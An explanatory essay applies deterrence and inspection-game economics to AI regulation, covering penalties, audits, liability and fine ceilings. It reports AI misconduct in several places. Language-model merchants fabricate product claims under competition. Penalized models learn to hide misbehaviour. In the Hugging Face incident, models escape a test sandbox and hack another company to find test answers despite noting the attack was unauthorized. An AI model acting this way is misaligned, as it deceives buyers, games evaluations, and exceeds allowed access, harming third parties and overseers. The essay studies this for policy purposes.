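An online marketplace often can't check whether a product is organic or waterproof. It sees only complaints, some from buyers who were misled and some from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a marketplace, in which language models wrote product listings for competing brands. Models under competitive pressure had fabrication rates of 63% to 80%, even when told to be honest.

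The researchers designed a penalty that lowers a merchant's reputation, and with it the merchant's sales:

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

Here D is the merchant's complaint rate, r its reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, and c the basic strength of the penalty. Merchants with complaint rates below the threshold τ receive no penalty. The threshold was about 7.5%, above the mistaken complaint rate of about 5%. The λ term makes the penalty harsher for merchants with good reputations, whose claims buyers scrutinize less. Without this term, deterrence would be 4.6 times weaker for the most trusted merchants, although that figure depends on an assumption about how quickly scrutiny fades.

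The band protected honest merchants, who kept all their sales. When the researchers removed it, honest merchants kept only 89%. But the band also permits some lying, because a merchant can fabricate claims until its complaint rate reaches τ. The share of its added claims that it can fabricate without penalty is

m × p_false / (p_det − p_false),

where p_det is the chance that a misled buyer complains, p_false the chance that a satisfied buyer does, and m the margin by which τ exceeds p_false. With a p_false of 0.05 and a margin of one half, a merchant can fabricate 5% of its added claims if p_det is 0.55, and 25% if p_det is 0.15. As p_det approaches τ, the platform can no longer tell liars from honest merchants.

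Yang and colleagues calculated the harm that would remain if a merchant lied exactly as much as the band allowed. On their scale, which is based on the share of buyers misled, the harm was 0.023 under the original conditions and 0.088 when p_det fell to 0.3. When mistaken complaints instead became four times as common, the harm rose to 0.125, because the band has to widen to keep protecting honest merchants.

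These figures assume a liar who calculates perfectly. Language models that were told about the band and asked to stay just inside it lied far too much, and harm reached 0.24 to 0.35. Their reputations collapsed, but they still hurt buyers more than a liar who calculated perfectly would have.

The penalty alone barely changed how much the models lied. It protected buyers mainly by reducing the liars' sales. Fabrication fell substantially only when the researchers also responded to a drop in a merchant's reputation with a note, blaming its last listing change and urging it to undo that change. When the note stayed in place for later rounds, the fabrication rate fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. The researchers call this self-interested honesty, but the note told merchants what to do, and every merchant that received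 it was also penalized, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the incentive.

### Paying to stay hidden

Violators can often lower their own chance of being detected. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that this is another reason the highest possible fine may not be best. The effort offenders put into avoiding a fine uses up society's resources, whereas the fine itself only transfers money.

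Suppose a violation gains an agent 10, and the authority detects half of all violations. Ignoring false positives, a fine of 20 is enough to deter the agent. Now suppose the agent can spend 3 on hiding the violation, which cuts the detection probability to 0.1. Its expected fine falls to 2, so it comes out ahead by 10 − 3 − 2 = 5. To deter it, the fine has to be 70, since 0.1 × 70 equals the 7 left after paying for concealment.

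Larger fines also make hiding more attractive. At a fine of 5, hiding would save the agent only 0.4 × 5 = 2 in expected fines, less than the 3 that hiding costs. At a fine of 20 it would save 8, and at 70 it would save 28. An authority that raises the fine each time agents find a new way to hide therefore increases the reward for finding the next one, and may soon reach a fine that the company can't pay. If an agent can escape detection altogether for less than 10, no fine deters it.

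Heyes (1994) cites extensive anecdotal evidence that firms have made their activities harder for environmental inspectors to check. Similarly, penalizing misbehavior detected during training has sometimes produced AI models that hide it.

False positives make it harder to deter agents who can hide their violations. If the authority also fines compliant agents with probability 0.05, hiding reduces the difference between a violator's and a compliant agent's chance of being fined to 0.05, and the fine has to be 140. Each compliant agent then expects to lose 7. If hiding lowers a violator's chance of being fined to 0.05, no fine can deter violations because violators and compliant agents face the same risk of being fined.

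Making concealment more expensive may be cheaper than raising the fine. In the example without false positives, raising the cost of concealment from 3 to 8 would make the original fine of 20 sufficient again, because the agent would gain 10, spend 8 and expect to pay 2. An authority could try to do this by requiring companies to keep hard-to-falsify records of their agents' decisions. Unlike a fine of 70, this rule wouldn't increase what an innocent company loses when the authority makes a mistake, but every company would have to pay to keep the records.

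## How to make inspection credible when the inspector has incentives too

Better records deter violations only if somebody checks them, and checking takes effort. In Becker's condition, the detection probability is fixed, but in practice an inspector chooses whether to look, and looking is a waste of time if everyone is obeying the law. An inspection game models the inspector's choice together with the choice to obey or violate the law.

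### Solving the inspection game

Suppose a company's AI agent can gain 5 in a period by violating a rule. An inspection costs the inspector 1 and always reveals any violation. If it reveals one, the company pays a fine of 50 and the inspector earns a reward of 10, perhaps a bonus. Each cell gives the company's payoff first.

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Company violates** | −45, 9 | 5, 0 |
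| **Company complies** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the company violates, the inspector prefers to inspect, and if the inspector inspects, the company prefers to comply. But if the company complies, the inspector saves 1 by not inspecting, and then the company prefers to violate again. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomize, which each is willing to do only if its two options have the same expected payoff.

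Let x be the probability of a violation and y the probability of an inspection. Inspecting earns the inspector 10x − 1 on average and not inspecting earns 0, so the inspector is indifferent when x = 1/10. Violating earns the company 5 − 50y and complying earns 0, so the company is indifferent when y = 5/50 = 1/10. In general,

violation rate = inspection cost / reward for a catch,

inspection rate = gain from violating / fine.

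Raising the fine lowers the inspection rate but not the violation rate. Doubling it to 100 halves inspections to 5% and leaves violations at 10%. The expected penalty for a violation is still 5, because inspections fall in proportion to the rise in the fine. The public pays half as much in rewards, but 95% of violations now escape detection instead of 90%.

The fine must still exceed the company's gain from a violation. At a fine of 4, the company violates even when it is certain to be inspected. Raising the fine from 4 to 6 cuts violations from 100% to 10%, but raising it further only reduces inspections. Getting violations below 10% requires changing the inspector's payoffs. Doubling the inspector's reward or halving the cost of an inspection would cut violations to 5%.

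### "Penalty has no impact on crime"

The political scientist George Tsebelis turned this result into a general criticism of deterrence theory. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), he contrasts going out without an umbrella with speeding when the police may be nearby. The chance of rain doesn't depend on how many people go out, but the police respond to how many people speed. He uses the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a rational opponent like the weather, and considers Becker's theory an example.

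The argument also applies to rewards for good behavior. If the government paid the company 2 whenever it complied, inspections would fall to 6% and violations would stay at 10%. Tsebelis also applies the argument to regulated industries, where it implies that larger fines don't make firms more law-abiding. In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, Tsebelis (1990) concludes that a government that wants less crime has to change the payoffs of the police. In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) gets the same result in one model where both sides have incomplete information and another where they have more strategies.

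This is a claim about equilibrium. Tsebelis accepts that a larger penalty may reduce violations in the short run, until the police notice and cut back on enforcement. If an agency reviews its inspection plans only every few years, the short run could be long enough to matter. As evidence, Tsebelis cites the many studies that found no clear effect of harsher penalties on crime. That is weak support, since legislatures tend to raise penalties when crime is rising, which would hide a deterrent effect.

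In *Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), William Bianco objected that the game should be a repeated one, and Peter Ordeshook that a model of crime needs more than two players. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) explains that repetition could let the two sides settle into a deal in which one doesn't break the rules as long as the other doesn't inspect. A larger penalty makes such a deal easier to sustain, so it can reduce crime after all.

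With the payoffs in the table, neither side would gain from this deal, because each already averages 0 in equilibrium. It becomes attractive if, for example, undetected violations embarrass the inspector and inspections disrupt compliant companies. Rauhut and Junker, like Tsebelis, find such deals plausible only in small towns with few police officers. But an agency that supervises the same handful of AI companies every year is in much the same position as a small-town police force.

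In *Further Reflections on the Counterintuitive Results of Mixed Equilibria Games*, Weissing and Ostrom (1991) found that whether Tsebelis's result holds depends on how a player is linked to others in a similar position. Suppose that in a mixed equilibrium the inspection rate and the violation rate are both 10%. A company has no reason of its own to violate at exactly that rate, since any other would be equally profitable, but only a violation rate of 10% leaves the inspector with no reason to change. With many companies, the 10% may be an average, and a fine can then affect which ones violate.

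Suppose one inspection covers two companies, A and B, and still costs 1, with a reward of 10 for each violator it finds. The inspector is now indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the two violation rates add up to 10%, for example if each company violates 5% of the time. If the government doubles the fine for A alone, the inspection rate stays at 10%, because B would always violate at any lower rate. A now expects to pay 10 in fines for a gain of 5, so it stops violating, but B's violation rate rises to 10% and the total stays the same.

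### Thieves and inspectors in the laboratory

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested the theory on 196 people, half of them potential thieves and half inspectors. They first earned money in a quiz. In each of 30 periods, a computer sorted them into new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. The potential thieves could steal from each other, and each inspector watched one of them. A theft gained the thief 5 and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 and earned 10 if it revealed a theft. The fine was 6 in half of the periods and 25 in the other half, and the order differed between sessions.

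In equilibrium, the theft rate should be 50% at both fines, while the inspection rate should fall from 83% to 20% when the fine rises. The observed ranges come from Rauhut and Junker's analysis and cover the middle half of the periods.

| | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspections, predicted | Inspections, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 6, played first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
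| Fine of 25, played second | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| Fine of 25, played first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| Fine of 6, played second | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

The larger fine reduced both theft and inspections. In an early analysis of the data, Rauhut (2006) estimated that theft fell by 21 percentage points and inspections by 15. The theory predicts no change in theft and a 63-point fall in inspections.

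Much of the deterrence came from inspectors who kept inspecting when it no longer made them money. When the fine of 25 came second, they inspected about 35% of the time, so a thief could expect to pay almost 9 in fines for a gain of 5. Fewer than half of the potential thieves stole, so the average inspection lost money.

Rauhut and Junker then simulated the experiment with software agents that remembered every past encounter and chose whichever option looked better. On average, these agents behaved as the equilibrium predicts, although their theft and inspection rates swung widely. The simulation matched the human results only when random noise made up about half of each decision. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because their strategic reasoning is limited. If so, an AI inspector that pursued its own reward more consistently than people do might cut back on inspections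 sooner, and a larger fine would deter less.

Tsebelis's advice to change the inspector's payoffs has more experimental support than the claim about penalties. In a laboratory experiment with 200 people, reported in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015), stronger incentives for inspectors reduced theft. They also led to more inspections, although in theory the inspection rate should not have changed.

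### When violators die out by chance

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, argue that penalties matter in a model with a limited number of people who learn by imitation. Citizens and inspectors meet at random, then each compares their payoff with that of a randomly chosen peer and may copy the peer who did better.

In an infinitely large population, this produces an endless cycle in which violations rise, inspections increase, violations fall, and inspectors inspect less again. The average violation rate over a full cycle is still the inspection cost divided by the reward, so the paradox remains. In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates one of the strategies on each side, and that strategy never returns because nobody is left to copy.

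A large fine makes violators more likely to die out, because the cycle passes so close to zero violations that chance can remove the last violators. It also makes inspectors slower to stop inspecting. In the model, the probability of copying a peer is the difference in payoffs divided by the largest payoff difference in the game, which is 45 with the payoffs in the inspection table. A violator who has just paid the fine is certain to copy a compliant peer, but an inspector who has wasted 1 on an inspection copies an idle colleague with a probability of only 1/45. At a fine of 100, that probability falls to 1/95, so inspectors keep inspecting while violators disappear.

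Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, with half of the citizens committing crimes and half of the inspectors inspecting at the start. Crime almost always died out when the fine was either very large or barely larger than the gain from crime. With the small fine, the cycle of crime and inspection passes close to the point where every inspector inspects. If the last idle inspector happens to start inspecting, the inspectors have no idle colleague to copy, so they never stop inspecting and crime dies out. Intermediate fines were the most likely to end with every citizen committing crimes.

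When there are far fewer inspectors than companies, the size of the fine again stops mattering. The outcome depends on whether the initial violation rate is above or below the inspection cost divided by the reward, which is 10% in the running example. If 5% of companies violate at the start, the expected reward for inspecting is less than its cost, so all the inspectors soon stop inspecting and every company ends up violating. If 50% violate, all the inspectors start inspecting and violations die out.

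The model restores an effect of penalties, but it relies on assumptions that may not hold for companies or AI agents. In the model, a larger fine on companies makes inspectors slower to notice that they are wasting their time, because both groups' payoffs are measured on the same scale. It is unclear why real inspectors would respond this way. The model also assumes that no one ever tries a strategy that has died out. A company that can calculate the gain from violating, or an AI agent that experiments while it learns, could rediscover violations after everyone else had stopped.

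### Binding the inspector

Now suppose the inspector commits to inspecting in 11% of periods, whatever happens, and the company believes it. Violating would earn the company an average of 5 − 0.11 × 50 = −0.5, so it always complies. The extra percentage point of inspections removes all the violations. The inspector spends 0.11 per period on inspections and never earns a reward. But if each violation would have done 20 of harm to other people, eliminating a 10% violation rate prevents an average of 2 of harm per period.

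This is the value of commitment, which means fixing an inspection policy in advance and carrying it out even when doing so is no longer in the authority's interest. Commitment also makes the fine useful again. At a fine of 100, inspecting in 6% of periods is enough to keep the company from ever violating. Becker's trade-off between detection and severity works if the authority can fix the detection probability.

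Tsebelis argued that an inspection rate above the equilibrium level wouldn't last, because once people stopped breaking the law, the police would want to inspect less. The argument applies to police who can change their minds, so a promise to inspect needs something to enforce it.

Inspectors are most tempted to stop inspecting when the policy is working, because every inspection then costs 1 and finds nothing. A manager who judges them by the violations they catch will see no results. Companies may also find it hard to tell whether inspections have stopped, since even with an 11% chance of inspection in each period, a company has about a 10% chance of going 20 periods without one.

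A legislature could require a minimum number of inspections and fund them in advance. The authority could choose companies by lottery and publish a count of all its inspections, including those that found nothing. The lottery results have to stay secret until the inspection begins, because a company that knew when it wouldn't be inspected would break the rules then.

Software that selects and checks AI agents' logs would remove the inspector's temptation to skip a visit, although whoever runs the software could still turn it off. Even if the inspector can't commit to inspecting, the software could help by making inspections cheaper. If a check costs 0.01 instead of 1 and the reward for a catch stays at 10, the equilibrium violation rate is 0.1%.

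### Paying a separate auditor

An authority that can't commit itself to inspecting can hire an auditor and choose how to pay it. Raising the reward for a catch from 10 to 100 would cut violations from 10% to 1%. But no reward would eliminate them, because an auditor paid only for catches stops inspecting when there is nothing to find.

If the auditor keeps the whole fine, a larger fine does reduce violations. The violation rate is then 1/50, or 2%, and doubling the fine halves it to 1%. Tsebelis's result holds only when the inspector's reward doesn't depend on the size of the fine.

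The authority could instead pay slightly more than 1 for each completed inspection, so that the auditor keeps working when every company complies. But the auditor would then earn as much for a careless inspection as for a thorough one. To correct this, the authority could plant realistic test violations and reward the auditor for finding them. If just over 10% of inspections contain a planted violation and the auditor earns 10 for finding it, careful inspection pays even when there are no real violations.

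Rewarding auditors for catching violators also creates risks of bribery and false accusation. Suppose the auditor earns 10 for reporting a violator that would have to pay 50. Any bribe between 10 and 50 leaves both better off than an honest report, and a larger fine widens that range. Giving the auditor the whole fine eliminates the range, but it also makes a false accusation worth 50 to the auditor. Someone therefore has to check the auditor's work. The same is true when developers train one AI model to audit another, as Agarwal and colleagues did.

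### Choosing whom to audit

An authority that can commit still has to divide its audits among many agents. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an agency that pays people according to what they report about themselves, as with Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for people who claim less than $2,000 in countable assets and meet other requirements.

In the basic model, the agency announces an audit probability for each possible report, and applicants then decide what to report. Each audit costs the agency a fixed amount and reveals any lie, and applicants caught lying pay a penalty. If the policy allows several equilibria, Das and colleagues judge it by the one worst for the agency. This guards against the problem in the hotel example, where a fine that could support honest reviews might still leave everyone posting fake ones.

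In their simplest example, half of the applicants are entitled to 1 and half to 2. The penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4, and an audit costs 1. If the agency audits high claims with probability p, an applicant entitled to 1 gets 1 by telling the truth and 2 − 4p by lying. These payoffs are equal at p = 1/4. Just above that rate, everyone is honest and the agency gets almost 1.875 per applicant. At exactly 1/4, applicants entitled to 1 do equally well by lying or telling the truth. In the worst equilibrium they all lie, and the agency gets 0.25. The agency can therefore get as close as it likes to 1.875 by auditing at a rate slightly above 1/4, but no policy is exactly optimal.

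With more than two possible reports, falsely claiming report k earns its payment minus the expected penalty. Let u be the most that any lie can earn. Applicants whose honest payment is above u tell the truth, and those whose honest payment is below u choose the lie that earns u. To hold the value of a lie at u, the agency audits report k with probability

(payment for k − u) / penalty for k.

Reports that yield less than u need no audits. The agency can find a nearly optimal policy by choosing which applicants will be honest and which false report the others will make. It audits the remaining high reports slightly more often so that no one prefers to make them. The number of combinations grows only with the square of the number of possible reports, so a computer can check them all. Das and colleagues also give a learning method for an agency that doesn't know how many applicants belong to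 each type. Over many rounds, the agency's average payoff approaches that of the best fixed policy.

The best policy sometimes tolerates lying. If nearly everyone is entitled to the highest payment, catching the few liars may cost more than it saves. In the simulations, an agency that maximized its own payoff audited more than one that maximized everyone's combined welfare, because an overpayment is a loss to the agency but only a transfer within society.

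Larger penalties can only help in this model. In the simple example, doubling the penalty to 8 lowers the necessary audit rate from 1/4 to 1/8, and applicants remain honest. As in Tsebelis's theory, a larger penalty reduces inspections, but here the agency's commitment to auditing has already stopped the violations. The agency must still resist the temptation to stop auditing once everyone is honest, which would save it about 0.06 per applicant.

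Das and colleagues also consider an agency with a fixed audit budget that can adjust its audits after seeing the reports. In the simple example, if the agency can audit at most 25 of every 100 applicants, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone claims the higher payment. With 26 audits, it can rule this out by threatening to spend its whole budget on high claims if too many people make them. If everyone is honest, only 50 applicants claim the higher payment, and 13 audits are enough to keep them honest. The other 13 are held in reserve to deter mass lying, though a budget committee might well see them as waste.

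These results assume so many applicants that no single report noticeably changes the overall pattern of reports. With only ten, one person's lie could change how the agency responds, so applicants would have to consider their own effect on the audit rate. Das and colleagues don't resolve this case or the case where audits make mistakes. A regulator of a few AI companies would probably face both problems. In the simple example, if an audit has only an 80% chance of revealing a lie, the necessary audit rate rises from 0.25 to about 0.31. If the chance is below 25%, even auditing every high claim isn't enough, and the agency needs a larger penalty or a better test.

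## When penalties on companies can be collected, and when they cannot

Raising a fine above what a company owns adds no deterrence, as in the earlier example of a company with assets of 20. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) studied people and firms that can cause more harm than they can pay for. The largest gain that a penalty can deter them from pursuing is

detection probability × the smaller of the fine and the assets within reach.

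If a company has assets of 100 and the probability of detection is 0.05, penalties can deter a gain of at most 5. To deter a gain of 10, the authority would have to detect violations twice as often or find another 100 to seize.

A court can collect a penalty only from assets it can seize when it gives judgment. A startup may have spent its investors' money on computing by then. A large company can run a risky agent through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. An AI company's market value rests mostly on the profits investors expect, and those expectations could collapse after a disaster.

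Shavell also showed that how much limited assets weaken deterrence depends on the liability rule. Suppose an accident would cause 1,000 of harm, and a precaution costing 3 cuts its probability from 10% to 5%. The company has assets of 50. Under strict liability, it pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. The precaution reduces its expected liability by only 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, which is less than the precaution costs, so the company doesn't take it. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it was careless. Taking the precaution therefore removes its whole expected liability of 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is more than the precaution costs, so the company takes it. In this example, a company needs assets above 60 for strict liability to make the precaution worthwhile, but only above 30 under negligence.

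A negligence rule has its own weaknesses. The court has to know which precautions were reasonable, which is hard when the technology is new. A company that has taken those precautions also has no reason to ask whether it should be running the agent at all.

### Harms that no company could pay for

A catastrophe caused by AI could cost far more than any developer owns, and in the worst case no court would be left to award damages. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes making developers pay for such risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the catastrophe the developer risked.

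Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets releases a system that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss from the catastrophe is only $5 million, because it can't pay more than $50 billion. Now suppose the system also has a 1 in 10 chance of a related accident that does $100 million of damage. Punitive damages of $9.95 billion for that accident would add $995 million to the developer's expected costs, which is the difference between the expected harm from the catastrophe and the developer's expected loss from it.

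The award depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. If that probability were 1 in 1,000, the punitive damages would have to be nearly $100 billion, twice what the developer owns, so the developer would again be judgment-proof. The proposal also depends on a warning accident, so it has no effect on a system whose first serious failure is the catastrophe.

American law is another obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. The award in the example is almost 100 times the compensatory damages. Damages on this scale would also give developers a strong reason to hide small accidents, the ones safety researchers most need to learn about.

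Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems. Insurance can restore the incentive to take care, but only if the insurer checks how careful the company is. For example, a company with assets of 100 might have a 1% chance of causing 10,000 of harm, and a precaution that costs 5 and halves that chance. Without insurance, the company can lose only its 100, so the precaution saves it 0.5 on average and isn't worth taking. With full coverage, a fair premium is 100 for a careless company and 50 for a careful one, so the precaution saves the company 50 if the insurer can tell whether it was taken. If the insurer can't tell, the premium is the same either way and the precaution saves the company nothing, which is even less than it saved without insurance.

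Pricing this coverage would be difficult. Experts at a Congressional Internet Caucus panel in October discussed copying the Price-Anderson Act, the US insurance and liability scheme for nuclear power (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). They pointed out that AI changes quickly and that different companies' systems may share vulnerabilities. Shared vulnerabilities are a particular problem for insurers, which rely on their customers not all having accidents at once. Price-Anderson also caps the nuclear industry's total liability, so an exact copy would still leave the largest harms uncovered.

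### Fines with a ceiling

Statutory maximums, rather than company assets, usually limit fines on the largest AI developers. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027, sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents, allows the attorney general to seek up to $1 million, as the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reported. The European Union's AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million for providers of general-purpose models, and at 7% or €35 million for practices the act prohibits outright, whichever is higher. The fixed amounts matter only for smaller companies.

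The table gives the largest gain that each ceiling could deter for a developer with an annual turnover of $10 billion.

| Law | Highest fine | Largest gain deterred, certain detection | Largest gain deterred, detection probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $3 million | $300,000 |
| SB 53, per violation | $1 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
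| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | $300 million | $300 million | $30 million |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | $700 million | $700 million | $70 million |

This developer takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. SB 53 lets the state fine a developer that breaks its own published safety framework. Suppose skipping a test required by the framework let the developer release a model two weeks earlier and earn an extra $20 million. The fine would be far too small to deter this, even if detection were certain. The EU's 3% maximum would be enough if the chance of detection were at least 7% and the authorities imposed the full amount, which they don't have to do.

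A low maximum fine can still deter violations that gain a developer little. Writing and publishing a safety framework may cost a developer less than $1 million, so the state fines could be large enough to make it publish one. They are much less likely to make it follow the framework when doing so is expensive.

The number of violations can matter more than the maximum penalty for each. A House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would set penalties of up to $20 million per day, according to a report on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website. Thirty days of violations would cost up to $600 million, twice the 3% ceiling for the developer in the table.

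Fines are also only part of what a company can lose. Victims can sue for damages, which caps on fines don't limit. A court can issue an injunction ordering the company to do something or stop doing it, and customers can leave. Executives can go to prison for some offenses, which deters them even when their companies have no money. These consequences can be much larger than a $1 million fine, but they all depend on someone finding out which company was responsible.

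### The Hugging Face incident

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and accessed some internal datasets and credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know which model was used.

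Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking abilities with some safeguards turned off, and they had broken out of the test environment to look for the test answers on Hugging Face's servers. In its fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI writes that "no human directed" the models' actions. One agent had noted that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorized, but the attack continued.

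The deterrence condition fits OpenAI's choices better than the agents'. The agents were pursuing a test result and had no money to lose. OpenAI decided how closely to isolate and monitor them, and when it tightened its controls after the incident, it acknowledged that this came "at the cost of research velocity". To deter looser controls, a penalty would have to outweigh what OpenAI gains from faster research.

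A team inside OpenAI had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant this was. A larger expected penalty might have led the company to pass on such warnings more reliably, but it could not have changed a decision that nobody realized they were making.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but OpenAI identified the culprit. If enforcement depends on companies identifying themselves, the law has to make disclosure cost them less than concealment. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company $10 million in lawsuits and lost business, and that outsiders would trace a concealed incident to the company with probability 0.2. With no extra penalty for concealment, hiding the incident costs $2 million on average. Disclosure becomes the better choice only if the extra penalty exceeds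 $40 million, and the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. At $40 million, the expected cost of hiding the incident is 0.2 × ($10 million + $40 million) = $10 million, the same as the cost of disclosing it.

It is also doubtful that SB 53 requires a developer to report a break-in like this one. The statute counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a separate category covers some models that deceive their developers. OpenAI has since asked California to amend the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could compromise other companies' confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

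The incident has set OpenAI back even without a fine. The company delayed its most advanced training runs, locked away the model mainly responsible and committed more computing power to monitoring. It also faces several lawsuits. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology under California's computer crime law, and another by Florida's attorney general against both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Florida wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved.

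California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face hack. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI chose to test its models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

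California is asking for $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Bonta refers to 80 known incidents. If each counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which would deter almost nothing. If a court treated each of the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log as a violation, that incident alone would come to $42.5 million. The state is also asking for an order requiring monitoring and secure testing environments. That could affect OpenAI's behavior much more than the fine, because it would require the precautions directly instead of trying to make them profitable.

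### A crime that nobody intended

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is hard to apply to the incident because prosecutors must prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If the law doesn't cover a company's conduct, the expected penalty is zero, as it was for pricing agents that colluded without an agreement.

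In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) interviewed lawyers who disagree about how far the statute reaches. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not bring a charge under the current text. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could plausibly say it didn't know one might happen. On that view, each publicized incident makes the next one easier to prosecute.

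On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill to close the gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the hacking law to companies that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations.

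Hawley's case for liability is essentially Becker's. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes his prediction that companies would attend more closely to how they develop and train their models if they knew they would be liable. Murphy's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, emphasizes prison time. Prison would make a difference even when a company can't pay a fine, because its executives can still lose their liberty.

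The standard for developers resembles negligence, since a developer with reasonable safeguards would escape liability. In Shavell's analysis, negligence remains effective at lower levels of assets than strict liability does. But courts would have to decide which safeguards are reasonable for systems that keep finding unexpected ways around them. Liability that depends on knowing about a capability can also discourage developers from testing for it. The phrase "reason to know" reduces that problem, because a developer that avoided testing could still be liable.

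Keith reported that panelists warned against assuming criminal intent whenever an agent breaks the law. Criminal law generally requires a particular state of mind, although recklessness is sometimes enough. On November 9, Dickinson Wright still described the bill as a proposal and noted that there was no federal statute on AI agents' liability.

Other bills would make it easier for victims to collect damages. Sen. Josh Hawley's office says in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* that the AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, allowing people harmed by them to bring product liability claims. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

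### When several companies' agents are involved

All of the agents in the Hugging Face incident worked for one company. Agents increasingly pass parts of their tasks to agents built by other companies, and they may choose those agents without asking anyone. If the result is harmful, it can be hard to tell whose agent caused the harm.

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument in 2024 from Air Canada, which had claimed that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer. Under AB 316, defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault.

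Anita Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, points out that the law doesn't specify how to divide responsibility among companies whose agents acted together. One company's agent might hand a task to a second company's agent, which calls a third. To show which agent caused the harm, a victim may need a record of every message between them, which most such systems don't keep.

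How the law divides responsibility also affects whether anyone takes precautions. Suppose three companies' agents together will cause 90 of harm, and any one of the companies could prevent it by spending 40. If the law splits the damages equally, each company expects to pay 30, so none of them spends 40. If the company whose agent assigned the tasks is liable for everything, it will spend 40 to prevent the harm and avoid paying 90.

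Srinivasan suggests that lawmakers consider, among other options, presuming that company liable unless it can rebut the presumption. This fails if the company is judgment-proof. A startup with assets of 25 would rather risk losing them than spend 40 on the precaution, even if the other two companies are rich. Joint and several liability protects victims against this by letting them collect the full amount from any of the three. But it may not lead any company to take the precaution, because solvent companies that later split the damages equally are back to paying 30 each.

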